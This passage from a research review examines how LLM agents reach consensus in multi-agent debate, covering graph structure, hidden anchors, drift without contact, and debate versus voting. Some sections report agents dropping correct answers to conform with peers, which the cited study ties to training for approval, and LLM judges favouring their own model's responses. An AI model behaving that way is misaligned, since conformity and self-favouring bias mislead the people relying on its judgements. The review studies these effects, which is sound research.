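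| Past meetings remembered | Well-mixed graphs | Clustered graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 419 | 926 |
| 10 | 615 | 190 |

With short memories, the well-mixed groups settled first, as averaging would suggest. With long memories, the clustered groups settled three times as fast, but on more than one letter, because each cluster quickly reinforced its own convention. If Mehdizadeh and Hilbert had recorded only the time until answers stopped changing, the clustered groups would have seemed to agree fastest.

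### Changing who meets when

None of these experiments tests the effect of contact order by itself. Yazici and colleagues kept each graph fixed for all 80 rounds. Dhayalkar's 12-agent groups followed changing schedules, but the study compared them with averaging on the same schedules, not with the aggregate graph. In random-pair naming games, both the order of contact and the pairs that meet change from run to run.

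Passaro and colleagues compared fixed contacts with contacts that changed before every meeting, keeping each agent's number of contacts the same. On a network with a few highly connected agents, changing contacts cut the median time to consensus by 14% across 42 combinations of model and words, and by 45% in the ten slowest combinations. Fixed contacts seem to sustain local agreements that conflict with the rest of the group. However, agents with changing contacts eventually meet far more of the group, which changes the aggregate graph, so the 14% combines the effect of meeting new agents with any effect of the order of meetings.

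*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) varied when three agents could see each other's economic forecasts. In one version, agents spoke in turn and read the earlier speakers in the same round. In another, they read nothing in the first round and everyone's first answers in the second. Both versions had six readings in total over two rounds. In a control, agents never saw each other's forecasts. Across 100 matched runs, the variance of the forecasts fell by similar amounts in all three conditions, with no significant difference between either debate and the control.

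That result doesn't rule out an effect of timing. The study measured how far variance fell between the first round and the second, but the agents who spoke in turn had already influenced each other in the first round. Any agreement they reached in that round lowered the starting variance instead of counting as a reduction. The two versions also used different links between agents, because the first speaker reads nobody in the first round.

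Reversing the speaking order in a two-agent debate has a larger effect. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Claude and GPT took turns giving verdicts on moral dilemmas. Nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round when Claude went first, compared with 40% when GPT did. The same two agents were in contact in both orders, but in the first round only the model that went second read the other's verdict, so the difference may come from how readily each model accepts the other's verdict. *When Order Matters* has the same limitation, since moving the strong agent from first to last also changes whose answers it reads before giving its own.

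El and colleagues had agents update at random times and reported results similar to those for simultaneous rounds. They tested whether their model still predicted opinions, not whether agents agreed equally fast under both kinds of timing. No published LLM experiment appears to change only the order of contacts while keeping the links and the number of messages the same.

### An experiment on order alone

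Three agents would be enough for a direct test. A, B and C are again in a line, with starting credences of 1, 0 and 0. A and B meet three times, and so do B and C. One set of groups alternates between the two links, beginning with A–B. Another set completes all three B–C meetings before A and B meet. Both sets have the same aggregate graph and the same number of messages on each link. Each agent also revises the same number of times in both sets, six for B and three each for A and C.

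The table shows how much of the original gap between the highest and lowest opinion should remain after the six meetings. The middle column gives the result of applying the time-averaged matrix six times.

| How far each agent moves towards its partner | Alternating links | Aggregate prediction | B–C meetings first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the gap | 2% | 18% | 50% |
| 40% of the gap | 10% | 26% | 50% |
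| 10% of the gap | 71% | 74% | 76% |

So averaging predicts that one order will reach agreement faster than the aggregate graph would predict, and the other slower. A pilot using single exchanges like Dhayalkar's should first measure how far agents move. If they move only 10% of the gap, the two orders will differ by only five percentage points, and the experiment would need many more groups.

Real agents rarely start at exactly 0 and 1. The experimenter could instead ask agents for blind answers, choose trios with one clear dissenter, and run copies of each trio through both orders. Half the trios should have the dissenter at C, with the orders mirrored, so that the dissenter isn't always in the same position. The prompts shouldn't state any weights. Each agent should see only its own last answer and its partner's, since a full transcript would pass on old opinions through links that aren't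 in the schedule.

Both agents in a meeting should answer at the same time in every condition. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) warns that the same model of opinion change can produce different outcomes depending on whether agents update in parallel or in sequence. If the timing varied between conditions, its effect would look like an effect of contact order.

In the no-contact control, A, B and C would reconsider on the same timetable but see only their own previous answers. The graph can't explain any disagreement that disappears under those conditions. If the two orders leave equal disagreement, but less than the control does, contact speeds up agreement and its order makes no detectable difference. If the results of the two orders differ by about as much as the measured weights predict, the mathematics of time-varying graphs applies to LLM agents as well. The experimenter should record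 the group's average credence separately, because a shared drift could take both sets of groups to the same wrong answer at different speeds.

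## What moves an agent's answer: its peers, its own prior, or being asked again

Agents that reconsider alone can still end up agreeing. Copies of one model share the same training, so each may drift towards the answer that training favours. A graph of which agents communicate can't predict the speed of that agreement, because communication doesn't cause it. An agent may also change its answer just because it is asked again. In a debate transcript, both effects look like peer influence.

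### A hidden anchor

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, add a pull of this kind to the averaging model. Each agent i has an anchor bᵢ that nobody observes directly, and in every round it moves towards its peer and its anchor at the same time. With one peer j, the rule is

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) − α[xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)] − βᵢ[xᵢ(t) − bᵢ],

where α is the strength of the peer's pull and βᵢ the strength of the anchor's. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, this is the rule that took the earlier agent from 0.50 to 0.45, away from its peer at 0.80, because its anchor was at 0.10.

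If β is 0, the rule is DeGroot averaging. If the anchor is the agent's own first answer, the rule becomes the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an older theory in which people always give some weight to their starting opinions. This kind of anchor keeps agents' answers apart, whereas a shared anchor brings them together. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* found that most of its LLM dialogues fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, although the agents were also very open to their peers' views.

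To recover the anchors, Pokharel and Dantu write each change of opinion as −α(xᵢ − xⱼ) − βᵢxᵢ + γᵢ, where γᵢ stands for βᵢbᵢ. Ordinary least squares then gives α, βᵢ and γᵢ, and dividing γᵢ by βᵢ gives the anchor. (When βᵢ is close to zero, the division magnifies any error.)

The model was tested on groups of three copies of an LLM, which diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, choosing from 42 diseases. The agents formed a directed ring, so each read the answers of one other agent. They first answered without seeing any other agent's answer, then revised for five rounds, stating their own probabilities each time. Running each of ten cases three times with each of three LLMs gave 90 runs.

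A model with more free parameters always fits the data it was fitted to better, so the useful test is how well it predicts new data. Pokharel and Dantu fitted each rule to two runs of a case and used it to predict the round-by-round changes in the third. A score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than predicting the average change every time.

| Model | Averaging | Anchored to first answer | Hidden anchor | Runs that left the starting range by more than 0.10 |
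|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 23% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 27% |

The hidden anchor clearly helps only for Llama. The score of −0.94 for gpt-oss comes mostly from one case, COVID, which scored −9.43. Without COVID, the hidden anchor scores about 0 and averaging scores 0.14. So averaging describes gpt-oss better, but leaves more than 85% of the variation in its changes unexplained.

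The last column shows how often some agent's probability for the correct disease rose well above every agent's starting value. In one Llama run it climbed from 0.60 to 0.93. Neither averaging nor an anchor at the agent's own first answer can produce such a rise. But the rise doesn't prove that a hidden anchor exists, because combining independent evidence can have the same effect. Two doctors who start from even odds and each reach 80% from independent evidence should both be at about 94% after comparing notes. Independent evidence is a less likely explanation here, since the agents were copies of one model reading the same symptoms, but the experiment had no control in which agents revised alone.

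The fitted β values also need care. They average 0.34 for Llama, 0.36 for Qwen and 0.34 for gpt-oss, and Pokharel and Dantu conclude that anchors pull about equally hard in all three models and differ only in where they lie. However, a regression over five steps produces an apparent pull even where none exists. If an agent's probabilities wandered at random, the fit could place the anchor in the middle of their path, and they would seem to keep returning to it. For a pure random walk, β comes out at about 0.5. The evidence for a real anchor is therefore Llama's success on unseen runs, and 0.34 is best treated as illustrative.

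### How fast agents agree with no contact

Pokharel and Dantu don't calculate what their rule implies for agents that never meet. The following calculation is an extension of their model, and it assumes that all agents have the same anchor b and the same β. With no peers, the rule becomes

xᵢ(t+1) − b = (1 − β)[xᵢ(t) − b].

Subtracting one agent's equation from another's removes b, so the gap between any two agents is multiplied by 1 − β each round. When β is 0.34, replacing λ₂ with 1 − β gives a halving time of about 1.7 rounds.

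In the earlier example of five agents checking a program, three have a credence of 0.9 and two have 0.2. The table compares averaging, where each agent reads all the others and keeps 60% of the weight on its own credence, with a case where the agents read nobody and share an anchor at 0.8.

| Round | Averaging: the two camps | Group mean | Shared anchor, no contact: the two camps | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
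| 0 | 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.76 and 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.87 and 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.69 and 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.84 and 0.54 | 0.72 |

Either way, the two dissenters change their verdict in the second round and all five agents call the program correct. The verdicts alone don't show which process occurred, but the group mean does, because this kind of averaging leaves it unchanged.

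The difference is greatest on poorly connected graphs. In a ring of 20 agents that each put 60% of the weight on their own answer and split the rest between two neighbours, averaging alone has a halving time of 35 rounds. In Pokharel and Dantu's rule, agents are pulled toward their peers and a shared anchor at once, and the anchor subtracts β from λ₂. With β = 0.34, the halving time falls to 1.6 rounds, compared with 1.7 if the agents had no contact at all. The group would agree more than twenty times as fast as it would by averaging alone, but almost none of that speed would come from communication, so a short halving time does not prove that communication is fast.

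Without contact, each agent settles at its own anchor. If those anchors differ, perhaps because the agents' prompts give them different roles, the disagreement never disappears.

### Whether the anchor is the model's own prior

An anchor inferred from a debate could be any steady influence on the answers, not necessarily the model's own prior. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) checked for that prior more directly by also asking each model for its opinion without assigning it one first. They gave each agent a starting opinion on a five-point scale and had pairs discuss twelve topics, from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi, for five rounds. Pairs usually moved close to a common point after the first exchange, and for many topics that point was near the opinion the model gave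 when none was assigned.

Their statistical model separates the other agent's influence from that of this default stance. On its own, the default stance explained the most variation in all six LLMs. In GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the other agent's influence tended to be at least as strong, though these two LLMs also changed their opinions least. Both influences faded within a few rounds in most LLMs, so the constant β in the calculation above probably describes only the start of a discussion.

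Brockers and colleagues also moved the anchor deliberately, by training copies of one model, Mixtral, on Telegram messages with different views of climate change. The point to which each copy's opinions converged shifted with its training. This is better evidence that the anchor comes from the model than a curve fit is.

Some apparent anchors come from the wording of the question. The researchers presented every statement in both a normal and a negated form, and some models tended to agree with both. Agents with this tendency will converge on "agree" whatever the topic.

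In larger groups, the model's prior predicts the outcome only moderately well. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents opposing stances and different subsets of the facts about ethical dilemmas and news stories. After three rounds, the majority matched the model's direct yes-or-no answer in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and the layout. Yazici and colleagues also attribute the consensus in their groups much more to the topic and the model's biases than to the starting opinions.

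### The same agents with and without peers

The clearest way to separate the effect of contact with peers from drift is to run the same agents twice, once together and once alone. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) did this in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* with 25 agents, each with a persona and an assigned stance, on four political topics. The agents used one of three small open models and wrote for ten rounds. A separate model scored each text from −1 to 1. Both versions of a run shared the same first round, so any difference between them arose after that round.

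When agents worked alone, the variance in their stances fell by 44% on average. In groups, it fell by 86% when every agent read every other agent, 82% on a graph of two loosely linked blocks, and 70% on a ring with a few shortcuts. Contact therefore reduced variance further, and 98 of 108 groups ended with less variance than the same agents did alone.

But contact with peers mattered least in the first round of revision, when convergence was fastest. The lone agents' mean variance fell from 0.573 to 0.315 in that round and then stayed level. The shares that Fadel and colleagues report imply that the groups' variance fell to between about 0.25 and 0.29 in the same round. The drop without peers was therefore about 80% to 90% as large as the drop in groups, so the speed of agreement over that round alone would mostly reflect something other than peer influence.

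The sudden stop suggests that this wasn't a steady drift towards an anchor. The first prompt included an instruction to match the strength of the wording to the assigned stance, and the later prompts omitted it. Much of the first drop may be agents moderating their language once that instruction was gone.

On average, the groups also became more extreme, which neither averaging nor the lone agents' drift would predict. Each run began with the two sides equally balanced, so averaging should have led to a neutral consensus, and agents working alone became more moderate. In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side.

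*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) includes a similar control on newer models. Ten agents discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds and filled in a six-question survey after each round. In the control, they filled in the survey without discussion, with their earlier answers in view. Some groups had mild personas, such as a rural mechanic who is sceptical of electric cars. Others had committed personas, such as the head of a taxpayers' union who opposes large public spending on principle. The table shows the standard deviation of opinions at the end, which for mild personas began at 0.47.

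| Model | Mild personas, alone | Mild personas, discussion | Committed personas, alone | Committed personas, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| claude-opus-5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | not tested | not tested |

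With mild personas, claude-opus-5 agents converged as far alone as they did in discussion. The gpt-4.1 agents moved apart when alone, so the fall from 0.47 to 0.34 in discussion understates how much discussion increased their agreement. Among claude-sonnet-5 agents, discussion preserved disagreement that would otherwise have faded.

Committed personas change the picture for claude-opus-5. Every agent stayed on its assigned side when alone, but 40% had left it by the end of a discussion. The same model can therefore converge mainly because of its prior under one prompt and partly because of its peers under another. (The control also removed the step of writing a statement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading peers.)

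These results also show the limits of fitting equations to debates, the method Pokharel and Dantu used. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues fitted several opinion models to the claude-opus-5 discussions with mild personas, the Friedkin–Johnsen model ranked first in all five runs. That model attributes convergence entirely to peer influence, yet the agents converged as far without peers. The alternatives included a shared drift, but it never ranked first.

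### Being asked again

On questions with a fixed set of answers, agents sometimes change their answers in no particular direction. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o independently answer 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions. They kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions, starting from the same point each time.

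| What the agent saw before answering again | Share that changed their answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing from its peers | 37.0% |
| Its peers' answers | 46.9% |
| Its peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

More than a third of the answers changed when agents reconsidered alone, with no peer information. Seeing peers' answers raised that share by about ten percentage points, and seeing their reasoning as well raised it by about four more. Of the agents that changed their answer after seeing their peers' answers, 55% also changed it when they reconsidered alone.

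Hao and colleagues call a change "strict conformity" if the agent kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it without reasons. This happened in 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer when alone. In another 487 pairs, the agent switched only after it also saw its peers' reasoning.

The 29.3% probably includes some changes that peers didn't cause, because the control tested each agent's stability only once. Suppose each agent has a 50% chance of changing its answer whenever it is asked again. A quarter of these agents will keep their answer in the control and change it in the peer condition, even if they ignore their peers. Because the peers are copies of the same model, the new answer will often match one of theirs.

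The 37% isn't a general rate either, because choosing questions on which copies disagree also selects those on which the model is unsure. The rate also depends on how the second request is worded. On all 198 questions of a graduate-level science test, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. The rate varies even more between models. On the main set of exam questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Seeing its peers' answers made Qwen3-Plus more stable, lowering its rate to 47.8%.

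Random changes in answers don't by themselves increase agreement, since as many groups should stop agreeing as start. They can seem to increase it if a study looks only at questions that began with disagreement. Suppose a model gives answer A 90% of the time. Five independent copies will be unanimous on 59% of such questions. If a researcher asks the copies only the remaining questions again, with no memory of their earlier answers, they will be unanimous on 59% of those too. Agreement on these questions would rise from zero to 59% with no influence and no drift. Agents that can see their earlier answers tend to repeat them, so the real effect should be smaller, but the only way to measure it is with a control in which agents have no contact with each other.

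### Agreeing in words and changing an answer

Agents can also sound as though they are converging while their answers don't change. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* tested this with 2026 models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, on 50 survey questions about political and social issues. Two or three agents answered independently and then debated. Before each turn, a prompt instructed the agent to be friendly or hostile, or left the tone open. With each reply, the agent reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering and which survey option it now chose.

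Tone greatly affected how often agents said they agreed, but their answers to the survey questions hardly changed. Friendly agents strongly agreed with 70.7% to 96.3% of messages and hostile agents with 9.5% to 19.3%, depending on the mix of models and the group's size. In debates between two agents, they switched options in only 4% to 5% of turns, so more than nine in ten final choices matched the first.

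An agent can strongly agree with a message that criticises its reasons and still keep its answer. In one debate, two agents both rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. The first challenged two of the second's arguments, and the second accepted the corrections, rewrote its reasoning and kept the same answer.

Stated agreement did predict a new answer in one situation. When agents strongly agreed with a peer that had pushed back, they switched options in 55% of cases in mixed groups and in every case in the other two kinds of group. But there were only about 20 such turns in each kind of group.

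The agents' answers may have been stable partly because the agents agreed from the start. In a further test, the researcher secretly told one agent to oppose the other's conclusion. The other agent leaned towards disagreement in 76.0% of replies, up from 25.7%, but it changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates.

An agent seems to anchor on its own first answer, the kind of anchoring that keeps agents' answers different. Before Qwen3.8-27B had stated a choice, it assigned an average probability of 45.9% to the option it later held. By its next turn, with its own answer now in the discussion, that probability was 93.0%, and it barely changed in later turns, even after objections. Arguments did weaken its support for the reasons it had given. After most objections, its most likely rating of its earlier position fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree".

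These answers may be more stable than those in the experiments with rapid convergence because the models are newer, but the starting opinions also differ. Fadel, Djurdjevac Conrad, Brockers, Wan and their colleagues all assigned opinions or personas to their agents, so many started far from what the model would say unprompted. In the survey debates, agents chose their own answers. An agent that already holds the model's default opinion can't drift toward it, so experiments with assigned opinions probably overstate how far a panel of checkers would drift from its own first verdicts. Such drift is still possible, because Shu's judges also began with their own verdicts and became more unanimous, though most of that rise appeared without any contact between them.

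## Whether reading peers corrects errors or spreads them

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers may be correcting a mistake or picking one up. Suppose a share p of agents are right before an exchange. If they abandon a share v of their right answers, and replace a share r of their wrong answers with the right one, the share that is right afterwards is

p′ = p(1 − v) + (1 − p)r.

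Reading peers' answers raises a group's accuracy if p, the share of agents that are right beforehand, is below r/(r + v), where r is the share of wrong answers that agents fix and v is the share of right answers they abandon. Above that threshold, it lowers accuracy. For example, agents that fix 20% of wrong answers and abandon 10% of right ones gain from an exchange only when fewer than two thirds of them are right. Agents that revise at these same rates can therefore gain accuracy on hard questions, where fewer of them start out right, and lose it on easy ones.

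One theory of multi-agent debate implies that the gains and losses from debate cancel on average, while another implies that the gains are larger.

### Counting answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, represent each agent's belief as a list of numbers, one for each possible answer. The agent's probability of giving an answer is that answer's number divided by the sum of all the numbers. After each round, the agent counts how many of the agents it read, itself included, gave each answer, and adds that count to the answer's number.

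Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. Each agent then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time it appears. On average, three agents answer correctly, so the weights become 6 and 4 and the chance of being right stays at 60%. If four are right, it rises to 70%, and if only one is right, it falls to 40%. Averaged over all possible sets of answers, it is still 60%.

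Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever that belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, as happens when identical agents all read one another. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. Reading peers' answers then doesn't, on average, move the agent's belief toward or away from the right answer.

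The theorem is about the average agent, and a group's vote can behave differently. In the example, a majority vote is right 68.3% of the time before any debate but 66.7% after one round, although each agent is still right 60% of the time. All five agents have added the same answers to their lists, which moves their beliefs in the same direction, so the vote corrects fewer individual errors.

The model also produces little agreement. The chance that two agents give the same answer starts at 52%, rises to 54% after one round and never passes 58%. So the model can explain why accuracy stays flat, but not why real groups become nearly unanimous after one or two exchanges.

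### Weighing reasons

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, assume that agents weigh what their peers write instead of counting answers. Each agent is unsure which interpretation of the task is right. After reading the responses z₁, …, zₙ to task x, it gives interpretation θ a weight proportional to

P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × ··· × P(zₙ | θ),

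and it answers according to those weights.

Suppose that after reading the task, an agent gives the right interpretation a 40% probability and a wrong one 60%. It then reads three responses. One is nine times as likely under the right interpretation as under the wrong one, and the other two are each twice as likely under the wrong one. The odds go from 4:6 to 36:24, so the agent's belief in the right interpretation rises to 60%, because the one good argument outweighs the two weak ones. Under Choi and colleagues' rule, one right answer and two wrong ones would have lowered that belief.

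Hu and colleagues prove that debate is more accurate than a vote on the first answers. They assume that the right interpretation fits the task best and leads to right answers most often. They also assume that responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed, and that at least one first response fits the right interpretation better than it fits any other.

As stated, those assumptions look too weak for the conclusion, because they set no minimum for how much better that one response must fit. If that response were only 10% more likely under the right interpretation, the odds in the example would become 4.4:24 and the belief would fall to about 15%.

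The two theories differ on whether a right answer influences agents more than a wrong one. Choi and colleagues assume it doesn't and count every answer equally. In Hu and colleagues' model, agents can judge how well each response fits each interpretation, so good reasoning can have more influence than bad.

When Choi and colleagues stopped agents from changing an answer once it was right, average accuracy after five rounds of debate rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for voting without debate. That method requires knowing the right answers in advance. They also tested one that doesn't, in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority. It reached 75.2%, which is better than ordinary debate but still below voting without debate.

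The formula also assumes that responses are independent. It multiplies the evidence from each one, so if three copies of a model make the same mistake, it counts the mistake three times. Estornell and Liu (2024), whose earlier theory also used interpretations of this kind, described a "tyranny of the majority". According to the summary of that work in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), agents in the minority tend to adopt the majority's answer, whether or not it is correct.

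### What the two teams measured

Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven sets of questions. The table shows average accuracy when every agent read every other.

| Model | Single agent | Vote, no debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting alone beat debate, and longer debates did worse. The average agent's accuracy stayed nearly flat on most sets of questions, as it would if it followed a martingale. But Qwen's average accuracy fell by four to nine points between the first and fifth rounds on three of the seven sets. The largest drop was in formal logic, from 49.4% to 40.5%. Reading peers seems to have done harm on those three sets.

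The method used to extract final answers from agents' text can change whether debate or voting scores higher. On grade-school mathematics, Choi and colleagues found that debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% when they used Du and colleagues' extraction method. When they told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some of debate's early advantage over voting may therefore have come from answers that the software extracted incorrectly.

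Hu and colleagues had seven copies of a model debate judgements, such as which of two responses was better, for up to ten rounds. Debate beat the initial vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, tied in one and lost in six, but most of the differences were smaller than their standard errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved by 0.8 to 4.1 points on all six sets of questions, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on one of them. These results fit neither theory fully, but one would expect them if some models can recognise better reasoning on some tasks.

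### Debate against revising alone

Agents may improve just by answering again, so comparing later answers with the first vote doesn't show what peers contribute. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) added two controls for this in *The Cost of Consensus*. Ten agents running the same model answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In debate, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and a shortened version of their reasoning. In the first control, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In the second, each read reasoning about unrelated problems, which tests whether a longer prompt alone changes the results.

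The mathematics set contains grade-school problems with their numbers replaced by large, unusual ones. The knowledge set covers subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table shows the accuracy of the group's vote after the third round and the number of tokens per problem.

| Questions and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Alone | Tokens, debate | Tokens, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
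| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Knowledge, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

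Debate never beat revising alone, and it used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because each agent read its peers' reasoning. For Qwen and Ministral, debate was significantly worse than the better control on both sets. For Llama, the differences were too small to be sure of.

When Qwen solved math problems, reading reasoning about other problems helped it more than reading reasoning about the same problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the texts about other problems were coherent solutions and may have contained useful arithmetic steps. Those texts therefore don't test the effect of distraction alone.

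Ministral's collapse on mathematics is less convincing because many answers were probably cut off. Agents could write at most 350 tokens, and debating agents averaged about 338 if the published counts cover only the final round. On the knowledge questions, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that the same limit made 82.2% of Ministral's debate answers unreadable, and they raised it to 1,024 tokens there but not for mathematics.

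The measurements also include the accuracy of individual agents, which can move in the opposite direction from the vote.

| Mathematics questions | Average agent, debate | Average agent, alone | Vote, debate | Vote, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1% | 54.0% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% | 32.2% | 39.3% | 41.0% |

In both cases, debate made the average agent better and the group's vote slightly worse. Voting added seven to nine points when agents had revised alone, but less than three after a debate. Agents also agreed more after debate. On average, 83.5% of the Qwen agents gave the group's most common answer, compared with 73.0% when they revised alone. As in the worked example of the martingale, a vote can correct fewer mistakes when agents share them.

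Bertalanič and Fortuna also report how often debating agents abandoned right answers and fixed wrong ones. For Qwen on mathematics the rates were 6.9% and 18.8%, so an exchange should raise the average agent's accuracy as long as it is below about 73%. For Llama on the knowledge questions they were 21.4% and 15.8%, which puts the break-even point at about 42%, close to where those agents already were. (These are averages, and the rates will differ from one question to the next.)

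Peers did correct some errors that agents didn't correct alone. In 3.4% of the Qwen runs on mathematics, the debating group was right and the group revising alone was wrong, while the reverse happened in 5.6%.

### Right answers abandoned

Debate lowered the accuracy of the majority vote in 15 of 21 comparisons for mixed groups and raised it in six, although weaker models might be expected to learn from stronger ones. Wynn and colleagues put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into groups of three in different combinations, and compared the vote before and after two rounds of debate.

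| Group | Questions | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama, two Mistral | General knowledge | 40.0% | 28.0% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | General knowledge | 65.8% | 58.8% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | General knowledge | 82.8% | 80.8% |
| One of each | General knowledge | 57.8% | 63.4% |
| One GPT, two Llama | Grade-school mathematics | 88.4% | 92.8% |

In one case, GPT-4o-mini was asked how much more likely a die is to land above 3 on one roll than to land on even numbers twice in a row. It correctly answered 25 percentage points. After reading the other agents' responses, it recalculated as though the same even number couldn't come up twice, and changed its answer to 33.33.

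Wynn and colleagues found that agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right in most settings, and they suggest that training for human approval has made models too ready to agree. The counts alone don't establish this explanation, because if 80% of agents are right and every agent is equally likely to switch, four times as many right answers as wrong ones will change. The study also had no control in which agents answered again without seeing their peers' answers.

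In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) divide an agent's revision of earlier work into two steps. The agent first has to treat an answer as open to question, which they call detection and measure by whether the answer changes. It then has to produce a better answer. Across 14 combinations of model, question set and method, in both debate and solitary revision, 53% to 94% of changed answers were wrong. Detection varied much more. In debates on hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 changed 9.2% of its answers between rounds, while Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 1.3%.

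Accuracy can rise during a debate even when most changes end in a wrong answer, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. In Nilayam and colleagues' debates on competition mathematics, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes ended in a wrong answer, yet accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Their conclusion that adding agents or rounds can't improve accuracy while most changes end this way therefore doesn't follow.

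Accuracy falls only when agents abandon right answers, and Nilayam and colleagues put such changes at under 2% of the total. Changes that rare seem too few to explain the largest loss in their debates, a fall from 42% to 33% for a very small Llama model on grade-school mathematics. The share of changed answers that are wrong is therefore a poor guide to whether debate helps, and the rates v and r have to be measured separately.

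### Noise, conformity and fast agreement

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, offers a theory of how a group can agree quickly on an answer that few of its members strongly favoured. It comes from the physics of magnets. Score one answer as +1 and the other as −1, and let m(t) be the group's average score in round t. Then

m(t+1) = tanh[β(J m(t) + h)].

Here J is the strength of conformity, h is the lean each agent has on its own, and β is high when the agents choose with little randomness. The S-shaped function tanh keeps the average between −1 and +1.

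When x is small, tanh(x) is close to x, so each round multiplies an existing lean by about βJ. If βJ is below 1, the group stays near its members' own lean, but if it is above 1, even a slight lean grows until nearly everyone agrees. The table shows the share of agents choosing the favoured answer when J = 1 and h = 0.05.

| Round | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before contact | 51% | 55% | 62% |
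| 2 | 52% | 65% | 95% |
| 3 | 52% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 52% | 93% | 100% |

Here, contact between agents turns a slight preference into a consensus, whereas DeGroot averaging with equal influence would leave the group's average unchanged. The change at βJ = 1 is abrupt only in very large groups. In a group of ten, chance differences between agents make it more gradual.

Okawa treats β as one divided by the sampling temperature, so lower temperatures should produce faster and more one-sided agreement. Most of the experiments used tasks with no right answer, such as choosing between the letters O and I. Two tasks had a measure of quality. In one, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built share portfolios. In the other, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged pairs of responses written by those two models.

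At temperatures below about 0.5, the groups settled on a biased consensus within one or two rounds. The portfolios concentrated on American shares, and the GPT-3.5 judges favoured GPT-3.5's responses. Compared with higher temperatures, the portfolios also had lower returns relative to the world market, and the GPT-3.5 judges agreed less with human judges.

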